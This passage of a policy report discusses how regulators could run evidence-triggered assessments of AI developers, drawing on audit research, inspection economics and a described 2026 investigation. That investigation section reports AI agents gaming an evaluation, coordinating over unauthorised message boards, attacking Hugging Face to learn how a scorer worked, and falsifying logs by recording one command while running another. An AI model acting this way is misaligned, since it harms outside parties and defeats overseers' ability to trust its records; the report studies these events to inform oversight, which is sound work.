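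If these steps explain the gap, the assessment should stop. If they don't, the examiners may need to look further, although the original suspicion limits how far they can go. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge. They make a good argument for breadth, since examining only one component can mislead. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its models exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without the safeguards.

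The regulator can allow for this by widening the scope in writing and naming the new evidence each time. For example, if staff deleted unfavourable runs of the refusal test, the examiners have a reason to check other tests by the same team.

### Four levels of assurance

How much anyone can conclude from an assessment depends on what the examiners could see. Brundage and colleagues describe this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their rough estimates.

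| Level | Time and access | What auditors can conclude | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model's outputs and a few internal documents | They found no glaring problem in one system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | They reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its rules in the areas they examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
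| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | The company is complying even if it tries hard to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

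At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it, while from AAL-2 upwards they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

AAL-1 is too weak for a triggered assessment, because the regulator already doubts what the company has said. AAL-2 fits better, because its auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and can detect cherry-picked results, which is necessary for checking the disputed figure. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and here that assumption may be in doubt. AAL-3 would largely remove the assumption, but the engagement would take years.

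A sensible compromise is to examine only the disputed claim, but in greater depth. Examiners would have AAL-3 powers only for that claim, including full access to the model and the authority to see any relevant record. They could then be fairly sure about one figure, but their findings would not cover the rest of the company.

Cost affects when an assessment is worth ordering. In the earlier illustration, where one breach in a hundred caused a $1 billion loss, a $5 million assessment was worth ordering only if the probability of a breach was at least 50 percent. At $1 million, the threshold falls to 10 percent. But Brundage's estimates are too rough to rely on, and the developer's own staff time might add a good deal to the cost.

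### Which resources help the examiners most

Developers resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals because it could reveal trade secrets, so it helps to know when examiners really need that access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how audit results changed with three resources: access, which ranged from the model's answers alone to the activity of its inner layers; data, the number of queries; and compute, the size of the small neural network they trained to do the audit.

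Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. With a reasonably large tool, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap itself can range from 0 to 1. A larger tool cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from internals makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside.

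Access mattered far more for detecting manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's answer to another. Goyal and her colleagues trained 1,500 more small classifiers and scored the tool by how often it ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the tool scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Giving the tool the raw number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average, and giving it all the inner layers added about 0.11 more. After roughly 100 queries per model, further queries improved the score little.

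The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Access to the inner layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With one inner layer and 100 examples, the tool scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 examples and no inner layers. But even with full access and the most data, it scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had learned to recognise and only 0.67 on others.

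The fairness result is the most relevant to the dispute over 2 and 4.5 percent. A compliance rate is also an average of outputs, so examiners would gain more from sending extra requests and grading them carefully than from examining the model's internals. They should ask for internals if they suspect that the developer is giving them false answers, because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, it is harder to fake the activity of many layers than to change a single output.

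These are reasonable starting assumptions, but there is little evidence for them. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers that took in only five numbers, which are very different from a model that writes software. In the third, the lies used to train the tool came from models instructed to deceive. The researchers also knew the right answer for every training case, but examiners of a real developer would not know the right answers.

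### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The fullest public example of an outside examination followed the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited the investigators, and no regulator had ordered the examination. They still ran into many of the problems that a regulator's examiners would face.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the work reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

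They agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Three asked for basic facts, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. The other four were:

- What were the main steps in the incident?
- Did the agents collaborate, and how?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?

OpenAI set the assessment period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records came from the last week, which is probably why The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the scope as a single week. The assessment did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

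#### What they found

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat, and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

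Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its codes. Their written reasoning shows they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

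*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that some agents recruited others to end their own runs early so that the group could learn how the scorer reacted. Greenblatt found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent also tampered with the evidence by making the record show one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious trials. Even so, a regulator should not assume that a developer's logs are accurate just because its staff are honest.

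#### What they could not establish

An internal OpenAI model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Examiners who could run it might have repeated the tasks with one condition changed, such as by leaving out the impossible ones, to see what caused the behaviour. The day before the first visit, METR had published a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the post's central questions were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. The agreed scope excluded the question about training.

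The investigators also depended on OpenAI to supply the records. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, so the set contained too many attackers and too few bystanders. After they raised the problem, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To check whether these were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Any examiner who can't search a company's systems directly could use the same check.

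They were less sure that the messages were unaltered. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the record but can't rule it out. This is another reason to order the preservation of evidence on the first day, and to keep the copy where neither the developer's staff nor its models can change it.

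Three people had six days to examine over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5 percent of the attackers had also run on. The reading agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. A regulator with the same quantity of evidence would also need AI to read it, but could use models from a different developer and have people check a random sample of the conclusions.

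OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. That may partly reassure readers who trust the investigators.

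On the LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter argued that the report could not count as independent because OpenAI could refuse to invite the investigators again, and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after air crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate. Both commenters are right. The investigators learned a great deal and were open about the limits of their investigation, but they could not require OpenAI to give them anything.

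### What a regulator could have required

A regulator with legal powers would have chosen its own questions, and the most important would have been about OpenAI. The investigation established what the agents did, but not whether the company had broken a rule. To determine that, examiners would need to know what staff expected before the test began, which safeguards they had approved, and when the first alarm reached someone who could stop the test.

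The regulator could also have demanded the main model, as the European Commission could if the AI Act covers the incident. OpenAI had encrypted the model rather than destroying it, so examiners could have run it on sealed computers. They could have followed the evidence from May to late July. They could also have described their findings without OpenAI's consent, as long as they protected trade secrets.

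The voluntary inquiry also had two advantages over one backed by legal powers. The first was that the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who were free to help and apparently did so willingly. The Commission has no express power to interview staff when it evaluates a model, and people answering under threat of a fine tend to bring lawyers. The second advantage was speed. The investigators began within about two weeks of the attack and published their results in the same week that the AI Office sent its first requests for information. A regulator could try to get both advantages by accepting a developer's cooperation while keeping its powers in reserve.

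### Who should do the work

Public staff can use legal powers and don't depend on a developer for their next contract. Private auditors are more likely to have worked with the largest models, but also more likely to want the developer's goodwill.

This pressure can affect even honest assessors. METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say that making an auditor's fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

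A triggered assessment would probably work best if a small public team led it, held the powers and wrote the findings, with private specialists under contract to the team. The regulator would choose and pay the specialists, perhaps from a levy on all covered developers, so that an innocent developer would not have to pay for its own investigation. Specialists would declare recent work for the developer or its rivals, and wait a set period before taking a job with either.

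The regulator also needs at least a few experts of its own. Without them, it couldn't tell a careful contractor from a careless one, or decide whether a developer's technical objection was serious.

### Protecting secrets and model weights

An assessment can do harm if information the examiners have seen leaks, such as a model's weights or training methods that could save a rival years of work. Attackers also target auditors. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

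The safest rule is never to send the model's weights to the examiners. Examiners would test the model at the developer's offices or in a sealed computing environment, and take out only their results. OpenAI used this approach in a separate pilot review of its system for monitoring agents, in which METR and Redwood Research placed one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

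Working on the developer's computers creates the opposite danger, that the developer will watch the tests and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want environments that protect both sides. They describe one such system, PySyft, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried on chips with a protected area that hides the data inside. So far the two organizations have used it only with small models that customers don't use. Until such systems can handle the largest models, a regulator will have to rely on simpler precautions. It can keep its questions secret until testing begins, and it can order the developer not to log the session, as the European Commission can.

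Dividing the work also limits the damage from a leak, because the person who checks the weights doesn't need access to staff messages, or vice versa. Merging companies use a similar method, in which a "clean team" sees a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where it could exploit them.

### Four possible endings

The examiners may clear the developer. In the example, they might find that the regulator's harness had left out an instruction that every customer's version contains. The regulator should then close the case, correct its own method and, if the assessment had become known, say publicly that it found no breach. It should clear the developer only on the claim and version that the examiners tested, because a later update could make the finding out of date.

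If the developer made an honest mistake, it should publish a corrected figure and fix the cause. The regulator should also ask which other results came from the same faulty process. Someone has to confirm the fix. In the pilot review, OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but CNA reports that the outside researchers had not verified this. An honest mistake can still be careless, and EU law allows fines for negligence. Developers will be more willing to admit mistakes if the regulator says in advance that prompt correction will normally end the matter.

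Examiners should pass evidence of a breach to other officials, who decide whether to seek a penalty, because people who have spent months pursuing a suspicion are poorly placed to judge it. The examiners should also hand over any evidence that favours the developer, and list the innocent explanations they tested and why each one failed.

The remaining possibility is that the examiners can't tell, and the right response then depends on why. If the developer withheld records without good cause, Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference, in which the auditors assume the missing material would have counted against it. Financial auditors have similar rules. It would be unfair to assume the same of a developer that never had a duty to keep the records, or whose model had altered them. In that case the regulator should order proper record-keeping and set a date for a new test. It should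 also describe the result as inconclusive, because announcing that it had "found no evidence" would sound like an acquittal.

### Deadlines, replies and publication

A regulator could set a firm timetable and allow one extension, since an assessment without a deadline can become a punishment in itself and one that ends too soon may miss the answer. The Hugging Face investigators planned a single two-day visit but made two more, and substantially revised their report after each of the additional visits. The periods below illustrate a timetable for a dispute about a single figure.

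| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator sends written notice of the discrepancy and the scope, and orders the developer to preserve logs and model versions |
| 14 | Both sides agree the test settings, or the regulator sets them |
| 60 | The examiners finish the new tests, the version check, the log review and the interviews |
| 67 | The regulator closes the case, continues, or widens the scope with written reasons |
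| 90 | The developer receives the draft findings and the evidence for them |
| 111 | The developer's reply is due |
| 125 | The regulator announces its decision to the developer |
| 155 | The regulator publishes a summary |

The regulator could add up to 90 days if it widens the scope. It should not have to wait until day 125 to act on an urgent danger. The 21 days allowed for a reply match the minimum in EU proceedings for a fine.

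The right to reply should let the developer correct facts but not negotiate the conclusions. Besides making redactions, OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, and the investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. That is normal between partners but would look bad in a regulator's finding. A regulator could record every change it makes after the reply and publish the developer's objections in full beside the findings.

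The opening of an assessment should normally stay confidential, because many people would take it as proof of guilt. The result should be public whenever the regulator finds a breach or requires a correction. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, the regulator, and giving outsiders a summary or a redacted version.

Developers may propose redactions, but the regulator should decide on them. It should mark each one, give the reason, such as a trade secret or a security risk, and state whether the hidden material affects the conclusion. The Hugging Face investigators could do some of this. In the pilot review, they could not even disclose that OpenAI had removed something, and the public got a broad summary of a 61-page report.

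Confidential cases should still appear in yearly totals. If the regulator published how many triggers fired, how many assessments followed and how each ended, outsiders could estimate how often it assessed an innocent developer.

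## Should evidence-triggered assessments replace routine or random ones?

A regulator should not rely on triggered assessments alone, because they miss breaches that produce no signal. The regulator can also audit every developer once a year, pick developers to audit at random, or place evaluators inside the company. Each method catches breaches that the others tend to miss, and there are few enough large developers that a regulator could combine these methods.

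### The case for waiting for evidence

Most developers probably comply, so most examinations made without suspicion will find nothing. In the earlier illustration, where 5 percent of reports were false, a regulator would carry out 20 examinations for each false report it found if it examined every report, but only about two if it examined just those flagged by the signal. Honest developers would spend less time on examiners and expose fewer secrets, and the regulator could use the savings to examine suspicious cases more deeply.

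Examiners who start from a specific suspicion also know what to investigate. If the refusal rate a developer reported differs from the one the regulator measured, they know which test to repeat and which logs to request, whereas a yearly auditor has to sample from everything the company does.

The most serious objection is that a trigger may fire only after irreversible harm. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. The process is also slow. If a developer starts to misreport just after a quarterly check, the regulator might take 90 days to measure the gap, 30 to repeat the test, 30 to decide on an assessment and 125 to reach a finding. That adds up to about nine months, during which the developer may release several new models.

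A regulator can step in earlier if near misses trigger assessments. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the boards, and the law had required it to report them, a regulator could have asked before the attack how well the company isolated its agents. In urgent cases the regulator can also order interim measures while it investigates. But both remedies depend on someone noticing an early sign, and some breaches give none. For risks that could kill many people, a regulator therefore has to examine the safeguards before anything looks wrong.

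### What economic theory adds

Most economic research on whom to audit concerns taxes and pollution. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1985) compared random tax audits with a cut-off rule, under which the authority audits everyone who reports an income below a set level and nobody who reports more. Under their assumptions, the cut-off rule did at least as well as random audits.

Suppose tax auditors examine everyone who reports an income below $60,000. People who earn $40,000 report it truthfully because they know they will be audited. People who earn $100,000 report exactly $60,000 and avoid an audit. The auditors never catch anyone, but if they stopped, high earners would report even less. An AI regulator might similarly examine every developer that reports very few incidents for its number of users. It should not scrap such a rule merely because the examinations find no breaches, since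 the rule may be why developers report honestly.

Winston Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance from the same number of inspections by inspecting past offenders more often.

Suppose that complying costs a company 10 a year, the fine for a breach is 16, and the regulator can inspect a sixth of all companies each year. If it picks them at random, a company that breaks the rules expects to pay 2.7 a year in fines, so it has no reason to comply. Now suppose the regulator instead inspects companies with a clean record 10 percent of the time and puts past offenders in a strict group that it inspects 50 percent of the time. A company caught for the first time pays no fine but joins the strict group, and leaves it after passing one inspection.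 The expected fine in the strict group is 8 a year, which is still less than the cost of complying. But a company that complies also has a 50 percent chance each year of leaving the strict group. If it values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, complying is cheaper overall. About a sixth of companies are in the strict group at any time and comply, whereas none would under random inspection.

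Harrington's approach could help where the law allows only small fines, as in South Korea. But in this example, the companies with clean records continue to break the rules. A regulator could accept violations of paperwork deadlines, but not of rules that protect a dangerous model from theft.

A regulator could also make companies compete to look honest, by estimating what each should have reported and auditing those whose reports fall furthest short. Scott Gilpatric, Christian Vossler and Michael McKee (2011) tested such a rule in a laboratory, with volunteers playing the companies, and found that the volunteers reported more honestly than under random audits.

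Comparing developers with their peers creates a risk of collusion. In tax experiments by Alm and McKee (2004), the audit rule compared each person's report with the group's average, and participants who could talk beforehand found it much easier to settle on low reports together. Large AI developers are few, hire one another's staff and meet in industry bodies, so they could drift towards the same lenient reporting practices without any explicit agreement. A regulator that uses peer comparisons should therefore base them on measurements it has made itself, not on the average of what developers report.

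### Experiments with inspections

The best field evidence for letting regulators choose their targets comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the rate of environmental inspections at one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator's staff chose.

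The researchers then modeled how the staff chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the staff expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That factor depends on the model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections did little. Duflo and colleagues also judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor, so targeting can be worthwhile even with a weak signal, provided that the signal identifies the worst offenders more often than chance would.

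The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) combined a numerical trigger with random selection between 1999 and 2014. It surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in dangerous industries each year and ranked them by the injuries they reported. In 2008, a workplace went on the main target list if, per 100 full-time workers, it had reported at least 11 injuries that led to days off, lighter duties or a transfer, or at least 9 that led to days off. The main list held about 3,500 workplaces. Many local offices could not inspect all of theirs, so software randomly selected which ones to inspect.

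Because this lottery chose workplaces at random, researchers could measure the effect of the inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared 6,977 selected listings with 9,164 that were not selected. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent drop.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA would have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces where an inspection was likely to make the most difference. Choosing those with the highest predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same researchers, puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in social benefits over ten years. They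 explain that a workplace with a bad record may already have fixed its hazards, and that some employers respond to an inspection more than others. These gains are predictions, since OSHA never tried either approach.

Random inspections also worked in California, which held its lottery among companies in dangerous industries. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* also reports no evidence of lower employment at the inspected companies. California's success is consistent with the disappointing result in Gujarat, because a lottery wastes less effort if most of the companies in the draw have real hazards to correct.

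OSHA's trigger relied on figures that employers reported themselves, which caused two problems. A critic writing for the Center for Progressive Reform argued that using the injury rate alone sent inspectors to many employers that had high rates but complied with the rules. Employers could also stay off the inspection list by reporting fewer injuries. OSHA therefore added some employers to the list for not answering the survey or for reporting very low rates. It also checked a random sample of answers against employers' own injury logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. These checks found little misreporting, but Johnson and colleagues warn that an inspection may lead an employer to report fewer injuries afterwards to avoid another visit.

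OSHA sent some workplaces that reported a high rate a warning letter instead of inspecting them, according to the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*. A request for information could play a similar role for AI.

### From thousands of workplaces to ten developers

These results apply only partly to AI. OSHA and its state partner agencies visit fewer than 1% of workplaces, according to The Regulatory Review, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose. An AI regulator overseeing ten developers could examine all of them every year. Its harder choice would be which of a developer's many models, tests and safeguards to examine closely.

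An AI regulator also couldn't copy OSHA's statistical targeting. Johnson and colleagues used more than 16,000 listings to predict where an inspection would help. Ten developers, each producing one record a year, would take 1,600 years to produce that many, and their models change every few months.

Workplace injuries are common, and a regulator that prevents 9 percent of them has clearly succeeded. But a catastrophe caused by AI would be rare and perhaps unprecedented, so a way of choosing assessments could perform well on average and still miss one disastrous case. Experienced inspectors in Gujarat could also rely on visible signs of pollution, whereas a falsified test result looks much like an honest one.

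OSHA's precautions against false figures apply to AI regulation too. If self-reported figures can trigger an assessment, companies have a reason to misstate them, however many companies there are. Like OSHA, an AI regulator should look into missing answers and suspiciously good ones, and check a random sample of reports against original records.

### The case for annual audits

An annual audit can find breaches that leave no evidence to trigger an assessment. A developer might promise to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then skip the test for one release. If the developer reports nothing unusual, there is no second value to compare with its report, so no discrepancy appears. An auditor checking each promise would ask for that test's records and find none. Illinois will require such audits from 2028.

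Cost is a weak objection when there are so few developers. Brundage estimates that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is roughly 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that only just meets the Illinois threshold of $500 million.

A better objection is that developers will learn to satisfy the auditor without becoming safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, an AI company produces just enough documentation to satisfy its customers, and it spends on preventing harm only to the extent that somebody might detect a failure and make it pay. Customers who would find it expensive to switch suppliers have little reason to look for failures, which further weakens the company's incentive to prevent harm.

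Burnat and Davidson give an example in which harm has a 60 percent probability if the company takes no precautions. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the company takes some precautions and the probability falls to 37 percent. Making it easier to switch reduces it to 27 percent. Adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero, and under their formula, rights that strong would be enough even if switching remained hard. They chose the inputs for illustration, so only the direction of these effects is informative. The model supports annual audits if the auditors can test what they are told. Auditors who only confirm that the documents exist would be checking something the company already does well.

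The known date is another weakness, because a developer can fix problems just before the auditors arrive. Auditors can reduce this problem by examining records from the whole year, covering every model released since their last visit. But they can't check everything from old records. If the developer tightened its safety filters the week before the visit and kept no record of the earlier settings, the auditors would see only the improved version.

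### A simulation of predictable checks

Burnat and Davidson (2026) also studied predictable checks in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, using only synthetic data. A simulated company files 12 reports, one every six months, and an auditor follows one of five policies. When the auditor checks a report, it compares the reported figure with the true one and flags any gap larger than chance would explain.

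The table shows the results for three kinds of misreporting. In the first, the company always overstates its figure by 5 percentage points. In the second, it does the same using a small sample. In the third, it knows the dates of the checks and reports honestly only on those dates.

| Policy | What the auditor does | Constant overstatement | Overstatement with a small sample | Honest only when checked |
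|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Checks one report | Detected after 5 rounds | Missed | Missed |
| Periodic | Checks every third report | After 2 | Missed | Missed |
| Random but published | Checks four reports chosen by lot, on dates the company knows | After 1.3 on average | Missed | Missed |
| Minimum sample | Checks every third report and flags any based on fewer than 500 cases | After 2 | After 2 | Missed |
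| Escalation | Checks two reports, and every later one after a gap above 4 points | After 4 | Missed | Missed |

The minimum sample helped because an auditor has to accept larger gaps when the sample is small. For a figure near 50 percent, the tolerance is about 9.8 points with 100 cases, so a 5-point overstatement could go undetected. The tolerance falls to 4.4 points with 500 cases, which is less than the overstatement, and to about 3.1 with 1,000. The rule would also flag a company that really had only 100 cases to report, so a regulator should treat such a flag as a reason to request more data, not as a sign of guilt.

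No policy caught the company that was honest only when checked, not even the one with random dates, because the company knew the dates. When the researchers repeated the random policy with secret dates, the auditor detected the misreporting in all 30 simulated runs. Detection took 1.3 rounds on average if the company overstated every report, and 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates and reported honestly on those it guessed. A regulator can therefore publish how it chooses dates as long as it keeps the dates secret. It can also publish how it chooses test questions while keeping the questions secret, though the effect of secrecy may vary by test. In another simulation, described in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), private questions made scores a better guide to users' satisfaction on most tests but a worse one on a few.

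The escalation policy is the closest of the five to a triggered assessment. When the company constantly overstated, escalation left only four reports unchecked, compared with eight under periodic checks. But when the company knew the timing of the first two checks, it reported honestly both times. The auditor saw no gap and never escalated, so the other ten reports were false, two more than under periodic checks. A regulator that relies on escalation has to make its early checks unpredictable, because later checks depend on what the early ones find.

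Escalation also failed against the small sample, for another reason. The auditor noticed the gap and checked more reports, but each had the same wide tolerance, so every check was too imprecise to prove anything.

Burnat and Davidson do not claim that real companies behave in these ways. Their simulated companies follow fixed rules without weighing profits against penalties, and the auditor, unlike any real AI regulator, always knows the true figure. The results show which safeguards can fail and why, but not how often companies misreport or how quickly a real regulator would notice.

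### The case for random audits

Random audits are the natural response to a company that behaves well only when it knows an audit is coming. They also fit American law, which allows inspections that follow a neutral plan.

But selecting whole developers at random works poorly when there are only ten. If the regulator selects two a year, each developer has about an even chance of avoiding assessment for three years in a row. The regulator also has to keep every developer eligible each year, because one that knew it was exempt after an audit could relax.

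Auditors would do better to visit every developer and choose at random what to examine than to wait for evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose each developer reports 20 figures a year, and auditors check five of them against the original logs without revealing beforehand which five. If the developer has falsified three, the auditors have a 60 percent chance of checking at least one of those. The developer can't tell which figures are safe to falsify, and the auditors do a quarter of the work of a full check.

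This sample would also let the regulator estimate how common misreporting is, which no trigger can do. With ten developers, the regulator would check 50 figures a year. If all 50 were sound, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of all the figures were false, provided that errors at one company were independent of one another. It could use that limit in place of the invented 5 percent in the earlier illustration. If auditors found false figures, the regulator could see how many its trigger had missed.

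The experiment in Gujarat shows that random checks can waste effort. But checking a reported figure against a log costs much less than inspecting a factory, and a regulator can select the more dangerous tests more often. Every figure should still have some chance of being checked, or developers will know which ones nobody checks.

### The case for evaluators inside the company

Some of the most serious risks arise before a developer reports or releases anything. Developers use their newest models internally to write software and run experiments, and an outside tester who sends questions to a finished model can't see how well the company controls these internal models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, usually at the developer's offices.

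The proposal builds on a trial at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic could not have reported these weaknesses, so they would not have triggered an assessment that depended on its reports.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models behave as their developers intend. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to give a reason.

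Under the proposal, serious incidents or major changes would still trigger a targeted investigation. Embedded evaluators could begin one quickly because they would already know the systems and have agreed terms of access, whereas METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI.

Developers worry about secrets because evaluators working in their offices will see things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Banks and nuclear power stations face the same problem and already accept inspectors on site.

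A harder problem is that evaluators may come to see things as the company does, because they depend on its staff for help every day and may hope to keep their posts. Permanent evaluators can also miss hazards. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, but plant workers discovered the hole in the reactor lid. Regulators can reduce both dangers by rotating evaluators every year or two and occasionally sending in a separate team to repeat part of their work.

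The arrangement also remains voluntary. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, but a company can narrow or withdraw such a promise when the findings become embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body. Until a law requires such reporting, embedded evaluators can supplement a regulator's powers but not replace them.

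### The incentive to hide incidents

Evidence-triggered assessments can make developers less willing to report problems to the regulator. California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 losses of control that the company itself disclosed. Other developers may conclude that looking hard for incidents and reporting them mainly helps prosecutors.

A developer that thinks only about money will report an incident if

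cost of reporting < chance of discovery × (cost of an assessment + penalty for concealment)

Suppose an assessment costs the developer $5 million in staff time, delays and lost business. If every report leads to an assessment, reporting also costs $5 million. If a prompt and complete report normally leads only to questions and a correction, reporting might cost $2 million. The table shows how large the penalty for concealment then has to be.

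| What happens after a report | 20 percent chance of discovery | 40 percent chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A full assessment | More than $20 million | More than $7.5 million |
| Questions and a correction | More than $5 million | Any penalty at all |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is enough only in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Under these assumptions, the state would need both lenient treatment for developers that report and a good chance of discovering those that don't. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, far more than any figure in the table.

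**Credit for self-reporting** lowers the cost on the left of the formula. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed that a regulator can reward self-reporting without weakening deterrence. Those who report pay a guaranteed penalty equal to what they would have paid, on average, by staying silent. American aviation has long had a version of this. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, unless the case involves an accident or a crime.

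For AI, credit for an honest report should reduce the penalty and spare the developer unnecessary intrusion, but it should not rule out an assessment. If the report reveals that a model can escape its test environment, the regulator still has to find out whether this could happen again. It can tell the developer in writing that it is examining a danger and doesn't suspect a breach. A developer should lose the credit if it waited to report until a journalist called or left out the most damaging facts.

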